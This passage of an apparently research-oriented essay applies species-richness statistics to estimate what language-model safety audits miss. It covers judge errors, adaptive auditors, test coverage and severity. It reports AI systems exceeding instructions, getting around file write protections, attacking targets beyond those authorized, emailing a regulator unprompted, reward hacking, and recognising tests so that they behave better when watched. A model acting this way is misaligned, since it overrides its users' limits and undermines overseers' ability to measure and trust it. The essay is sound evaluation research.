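| Draws are independent and their distribution is fixed | Holds for blackbox fuzzers only | Either direction |
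| The target ignores being tested | Holds for ordinary programs | Usually too low |
| The search can reach everything that matters | Fails | Too low |
| Rare species are no worse than common ones | Fails | The count may be right but misleading |

### Where one kind of behavior ends

The estimators require a rule that assigns every find to a species, and two people who apply the rule should get the same answer. Fuzzing teams have such a rule for branches. For bugs, an engineer can eventually determine whether two crashes share a cause by finding the faulty line of code. Language model auditors have no faulty line to find, so they have to choose where one kind of behavior ends and another begins.

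Microbial ecologists have measured how much such choices affect the estimate. They treat groups of similar genetic sequences as species. *Alignment and clustering of phylogenetic markers* compares many ways of forming these groups on data whose true species were known. Chao's estimator gave a total of 67 when applied to the true species and between 84 and 466 when applied to the computed groups. A method that splits one species into several groups can create many singletons, which raise the estimate. Merging has the opposite effect, as when the second reader of the 400 transcripts merged four singletons into known kinds and halved the bound.

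Judges disagree even about behaviors that are already defined. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) had three models score the same Petri transcripts for harmful compliance, sycophancy and reward hacking, which here means using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. Agreement was moderate, between 0.63 and 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Sorting unexpected behaviors into kinds is harder, so agreement on it is probably lower.

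Findings are easier to count when the judge answers a narrower question. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) studied coding agents that exceed their instructions. For each of three scenarios, a judge checked only whether one specific act occurred, such as getting around the write protection on a file, and marked close calls. This produces countable species, but only for acts that somebody thought of beforehand. In an open-ended audit, two people can group the findings separately and calculate the estimates from both groupings. If the two sets of estimates lead to different decisions, the audit can't support either decision.

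### Judge errors become singletons

Suppose the judge was wrong about only six of the 400 transcripts, and each mistake produced one of the audit's 14 singletons. Without those six, the audit has found 25 kinds, eight of them singletons. The lower bound on unseen kinds falls from about 20 to about six, and the share found rises from at most 61% to at most 80%.

False findings tend to be singletons because a real behavior can recur in other runs, while a false alarm often comes from a peculiarity of one transcript. *Peptide markers of aminoacyl tRNA synthetases facilitate taxa counting in metagenomic data* shows this effect with protein fragments that identify microbes. The researchers added random errors at a rate of 1% and counted only the items seen at least twice. This count was close to the number of items seen at least once in the original data, so most of the errors had appeared only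 once.

A longer audit doesn't fix the error caused by false alarms. If 1.5% of runs produce an unrelated false alarm, 4,000 runs add 60 false singletons. The Good-Turing estimate then stays near 0.015 or above, however few real behaviors remain to be found, and the audit never appears finished. Chao's bound can rise as the audit continues, because it squares the number of singletons.

Ignoring every kind seen only once is worse. In the example, 17 kinds would remain, none of them singletons, and both estimators would estimate the unseen part as zero. In *Nonparametric richness estimators Chao1 and ACE must not be used*, Deng, Umbach and Neufeld (2024) describe ecologists making this mistake. Popular software for cleaning genetic data deletes sequences seen only once because it can't distinguish rare microbes from reading errors. Many researchers have then applied Chao1 or ACE to the remaining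 data, which Deng and colleagues say gives meaningless results. They also consider the estimators highly questionable when researchers keep the singletons, since a large proportion of those are errors.

They recommend grouping sequences that are at least 97% alike, so that a misread sequence usually joins the group it came from. But coarse groups can also hide real variation. *ASV vs OTUs clustering* prefers exact sequences, partly because grouping lowers estimates of richness. *Divergence thresholds and divergent biodiversity estimates* found that keeping singletons produced extra groups for species the researchers had already identified, but in a few cases revealed a species they would otherwise have missed.

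Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, offer a correction. They estimate the true number of singletons from the species seen two, three and four times, provided that those counts are reliable. Audits rarely have enough data for this. By the same inequality that gives Chao's bound, the expected number of singletons is at least about

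$$\frac{2f_2^2}{3f_3},$$

where $f_3$ is the number of species seen three times. With the audit's five doubletons, this gives 8.3 if $f_3$ is two and 4.2 if it is four. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data* had to modify Chiu and Chao's own method because it could give negative results when data were sparse.

Auditors, unlike ecologists, can reread the evidence behind every singleton. They should also check a random sample of transcripts that the judge passed. Random misses do little damage. If the judge overlooks half of all occurrences at random, every behavior appears half as common, and the table looks like that of a shorter audit. But a behavior that the judge always overlooks never enters the table. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a related concern that evaluators largely from one model family may agree because they share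 assumptions.

Researchers have measured few of these error rates. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) hand-labeled 65 Petri transcripts to choose a judge for one dimension, whether the target says it suspects it is being tested. A judge that scored one dimension at a time matched the human labels better than Petri's default judge, which scores all dimensions at once. The researchers did not check the misbehavior scores against human labels, although an audit's frequency table depends on those scores.

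### One prompt, many answers

A crashing input normally crashes the program every time, unless the bug depends on something like thread timing. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a scenario elicits a behavior at some rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, estimated such rates for 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures, the setting that controls this randomness. The average rate barely changed except at the highest temperatures, but the rates of individual prompts became much more varied as the temperature rose, so the average hid large changes for particular prompts.

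The estimators still work despite this randomness, because they depend only on the overall chance that a run shows a behavior. That chance is 1% whether one seed in 100 always elicits the behavior or every seed elicits it once in 100 attempts. In both cases, the operator should expect about four sightings in 400 runs with different seeds. The difference affects what the operator should do next, because repeating the seeds that gave clean runs would find nothing in the first case but would work as well as writing new seeds in the second.

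Operators can introduce errors when they try to confirm findings by repeating the scenario. If a scenario elicits a behavior in 5% of attempts, ten repeats will all be clean about 60% of the time. An operator who then deletes the finding removes a real singleton and makes the audit look more complete than it is. The original transcript already shows that the behavior occurred, provided the judge read it correctly.

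Checking a repair is also slower than in fuzzing, where the developer can often rerun the crashing input once. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is now below 5%, the operator needs 59 repeats without a failure. The operator should record the temperature and system prompt as part of the target's definition, since changing either can change how often every behavior occurs.

### Auditors that repeat themselves or learn

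*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) uses only about ten samples to estimate how widely a model's answers to one question vary. The method assumes independent draws from one distribution, which is realistic when every answer starts from the same prompt and settings. In an audit, another model writes much of each scenario, so the distribution depends on that model's tendencies and on the material the operator gives it.

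Slater and colleagues found that small changes to what the auditor reads have large effects. When they gave Petri's auditor a real codebase for inspiration, the average reward hacking score, on Petri's scale from 1 to 10, fell from 4.8 to 1.3 with one combination of auditor and target, and from 3.9 to 1.8 with another. Giving the auditor transcripts of the target's performance on a related benchmark raised the score in all four combinations, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. The benchmark's abstract alone produced most of that increase. Each average comes from about 20 runs, but the differences are large. An operator who adds a paragraph of background halfway through an audit may therefore sample from a very different distribution afterwards.

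Random sampling doesn't guarantee variety. Lim and Neo took their scenarios from a pool of 716 real coding sessions. A random sample of 100 would have included about 30 from a single codebase, so they balanced the sample across codebases. An auditor that keeps reusing similar scenarios also produces too little variety, and the estimates then describe only what more runs of that auditor would find.

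Some auditors also learn during the run. *CART* (Zhang, Lv et al., 2026) describes a system that first covers its risk categories broadly, then concentrates on those in which it has found failures. The system found more failures than a fixed set of prompts on every target for which the paper compares the two. But suppose a behavior appears in 1% of the tests in its category. If ten categories share 1,000 tests equally, the chance of finding it is 63%. If the system gives that category only 20 tests because the early ones found nothing, the chance is 18%. Zhang and colleagues warn that CART's failure rates describe what its search discovers, not how often failures happen in deployment.

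CART has the same adaptive bias as greybox fuzzing, but it also learns from a judge's verdicts. If the judge raises a false alarm, CART directs more tests to that category, so the error affects later sampling as well as the count. Zhang and colleagues found that different pairings of test writer and judge steered the search towards different evidence.

CART also varies its tests to avoid repetition. This can push the error in the opposite direction, because an auditor that avoids earlier findings produces few doubletons even when little remains to be found. If all 31 kinds in the example were singletons for this reason, Chao's formula for tables without doubletons would estimate 465 unseen kinds.

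The fix is again to explore first and then freeze the setup. The mean local estimator, which keeps a separate record for each seed of a greybox fuzzer, doesn't transfer easily to language models. An operator could keep a record for each risk category, but CART's test writer reads earlier results from the same category, so the distribution of tests changes within each category too.

### Targets that recognise a test

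Ordinary programs process an input the same way whether it comes from a fuzzer or a customer. Language models may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that testing could therefore miss dangerous capabilities.

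How wrong the estimates are depends on which runs the target recognises as tests. Suppose it recognises 90% of runs at random and never misbehaves in those. Each kind of misbehavior is then a tenth as common in the audit as in real use, so 400 runs provide about as much evidence as 40. If all 400 are clean, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.75% on the rate of misbehavior in real use, but the correct limit is 7.5%. If the target always recognises a particular type of scenario, misbehavior that occurs only in that type can't appear in the audit. It leaves no singletons, so the species estimators can't account for it.

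Models may find dangerous scenarios especially easy to recognise as tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates awareness caused by the task from awareness caused by the simulated environment. It took real coding tasks from the institute and ran them in the evaluation environment, so that any difference from the real sessions came from the environment. A better simulation can remove clues such as inconsistent tool results. But Anthropic points out that many Petri seeds need unusual authority or access to secrets, because those conditions trigger the behaviour the seed is meant to test.

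Researchers measure a target model's awareness of being tested in two ways. They can count how often the target says it suspects a test, which misses any suspicion it doesn't express. Or they can show it an audit and a real conversation and ask which is more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the target picks the audit, and it would be 50% if the target couldn't tell them apart. Ahlqvist and colleagues regard the first measure as a lower bound on awareness and the second as probably closer to an upper bound, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise.

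To make audits more realistic, they had the auditor draft four versions of every message. A second copy of the target criticised each draft, the auditor revised it, and the copy chose the most realistic version. The realism win rate rose on all four targets but stayed far from 50%:

| Target | Standard Petri audit | With refined messages |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
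| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Voiced suspicion and the realism win rate can lead to very different conclusions. With another version of the method, the average score for voiced suspicion on Opus 4.7 fell from 19% of the maximum to under 1%, but the realism win rate reached only 11%. An operator who looked only at voiced suspicion would have thought the problem was solved. The same caution applies to Petri 2.0, whose realism filter and rewritten seeds together cut voiced awareness on Claude models by a median of 47.3%.

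Audits work better when they start from real material than when they are invented from scratch. Lim and Neo cut real coding sessions partway through and had an auditor continue them. A judge rated these continuations as more realistic than other real sessions 42% of the time, versus 43% for the original sessions and 29% for invented audits. Across 900 audits, no target's output stated that it was being tested, and the output of five seemed to express uncertainty about it. However, the realism comparison used only ten source sessions, and each audit had at most three exchanges.

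OpenAI's Deployment Simulation replays the beginnings of past user conversations and lets a new model continue them. According to Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks*, GPT-5.2 classed 99.72% of older evaluations as tests but only 5.12% of simulated conversations, close to the 5.38% for real traffic. These are OpenAI's own figures, and outside auditors don't have comparable data.

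A model's awareness of being tested matters only as far as it changes behavior, and so far the measured changes are small. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model voices this awareness much more often than earlier models and that its internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, but that the effects on behavior are modest. For an earlier model, the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of being tested. The model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful system prompts, so ordinary audits had probably undercounted these behaviors. Average scores can also hide larger effects on rare behaviors. If awareness completely suppresses one of 30 behaviors, the average hardly changes, but the audit misses that behavior.

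A good result can therefore be hard to interpret. OpenAI placed a forbidden shortcut in a set of difficult hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit it in most runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs. Astra may have become better behaved, or better at spotting the trap. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment results can show. It also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. The simulation is better evidence of an improvement because real tasks are less likely to look like traps.

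Unrealistic audits can also reveal behavior that real use would seldom provoke. When Ahlqvist and colleagues made their audits more realistic, the score for concerning behavior rose on three targets but fell on GPT-5.5. In standard audits, GPT-5.5 often took drastic action that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, after the auditor staged obvious wrongdoing and left no human to contact. The realistic audits didn't create that situation. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work more often in the realistic audits. Changing an audit's realism therefore changes which species it finds and how often.

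No formula corrects an estimate for evaluation awareness. Realistic scenarios reduce the problem but have drawbacks. Refining the messages made GPT-5.5's audits drift away from their seeds, and in a comparison at similar cost, longer audits with many branches found more concerning behavior but looked less realistic. An operator who mainly wants to discover new kinds of concerning behavior might accept the less realistic audits, but one who wants to predict behavior in real use should not.

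### What the seeds leave out

An audit can't find a behavior if none of its seeds give the target a chance to show it, just as a fuzzer can't find bugs in code that its driver never calls. But a fuzzing team can compare its coverage with the source code to see which functions its inputs never reached. Auditors have no equivalent check because nobody has a list of everything a language model might do.

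In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) tested what a search in only one language can miss. The test put 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English benchmark, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta. None of the 75 responses to the English requests was unsafe, but 35 of the 375 responses (9.3%) to machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog were. From the English results alone, an auditor using the rule of three would have put the rate of unsafe responses below 4%. That limit would have been reasonable for more English requests of the same sort, but the English results gave no basis for applying it to the other five languages.

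The experiment is small, and a model labeled the responses. For example, Yoruba's rate of 24% on one group of requests comes from six responses that no Yoruba speaker checked. Part of the difference could be due to the model making more false alarms outside English. Poor translations might instead shrink the difference, by making requests less effective than a native speaker's.

Gaikwad argues that automated search can't close such gaps, because an optimiser confined to a list of harms can't detect a missing entry. He compares this with US drug trials, where rules kept most women of childbearing age out of early studies from 1977 to 1993. More trials of the same kind would not have shown how the drugs affected these women. His claim is too strong for a tool such as Petri, whose operator could prompt a model to suggest missing languages or settings. But someone has to think of doing so, and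 the suggestions would reflect that model's training.

New scenarios often follow incidents. *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that OpenAI built after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The test checks whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorized targets. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond them in 48% of cases and Astra in none. At 48%, an audit that included such a scenario would have found the behavior within a few runs, but an audit without one had no chance of finding it.

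Lim and Neo's results show that the rates depend strongly on the seeds. Across three scenarios and three models, the share of audits that showed the behavior ranged from 1% to 94%, and the scenario usually mattered more than the model. Their method for making audits realistic also narrows the search, because all their sessions are English-language coding work in one tool. An operator who uses it gets better evidence about that setting but none about medical advice or conversations in Hindi.

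A better seed pool needs contributors from outside the original team, especially people who know other languages and uses of the model. Gaikwad recommends that every benchmark state which languages, jurisdictions and settings it leaves out. An audit report could state its own omissions next to its estimates. He also suggests separate measures of how quickly evaluators find new categories of harm and how thoroughly they search the known ones, because the discovery curve for existing seeds can flatten while new contributors are still adding categories.

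### When one behavior matters more than the rest

Chao's bound counts all unseen species equally, whether the species is a habit of flattery or a willingness to sabotage a power station. Fuzzing teams have the same problem, since a cosmetic error counts as much as a flaw that lets an attacker take over a computer. In both fields, the rare species may be worse than the common ones, because developers have probably already fixed the problems that were both frequent and serious.

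Good and Turing's argument can take severity into account if the operator can put a number on it. Set aside one run at random and add up the severity of the kinds that only this run showed. On average, this gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{singletons}} s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the severity of kind *i*. This estimates how much harm from unseen kinds the next run will show. If all 14 singletons have a severity of 1, the result is 14/400, or 0.035 per run.

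Suppose the target also has an unseen behavior with a severity of 10,000 that appears once in 10,000 runs. It adds an average severity of 1 per run, almost 30 times the estimate of about 0.035. But 96% of audits with 400 runs would miss it and still give that estimate. Most of the others would see it once and give an estimate of about 25. The formula is right on average, but almost no audit would come close to the true value.

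Severity scores need their own rules. Lim and Neo's judges rate how far the target exceeded its instructions separately from how much damage that could do. On the first measure, their three models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 out of 10, because about seven in ten audits received the lowest score and a few received much higher ones. The averages therefore show little about the worst cases. The seriousness of an act also depends on its context. When an instruction file explicitly prohibited getting around file protections, two models stopped doing it entirely but Kimi K3 continued. An operator who treats every instance as the same kind of act, with the same severity, would miss that difference.

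Combining severity with other qualities can hide the most important finds. CART records severity, how far the damage would spread, how reproducible the failure is and how confident the judge is, and combines them into one risk score. Including reproducibility helps engineers decide what to fix first, but it lowers the score of a disastrous behavior that appears once and can't easily be repeated. The operator should keep severity as a separate column and have a person read every severe finding, even if it is a singleton.

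The total number of unseen kinds is the wrong quantity to estimate for the few behaviors that would outweigh everything else. The operator can instead name each of these behaviors, search for it directly, and test that search on models with the behavior planted in them. This doesn't cover any disastrous behavior that nobody has thought to name.
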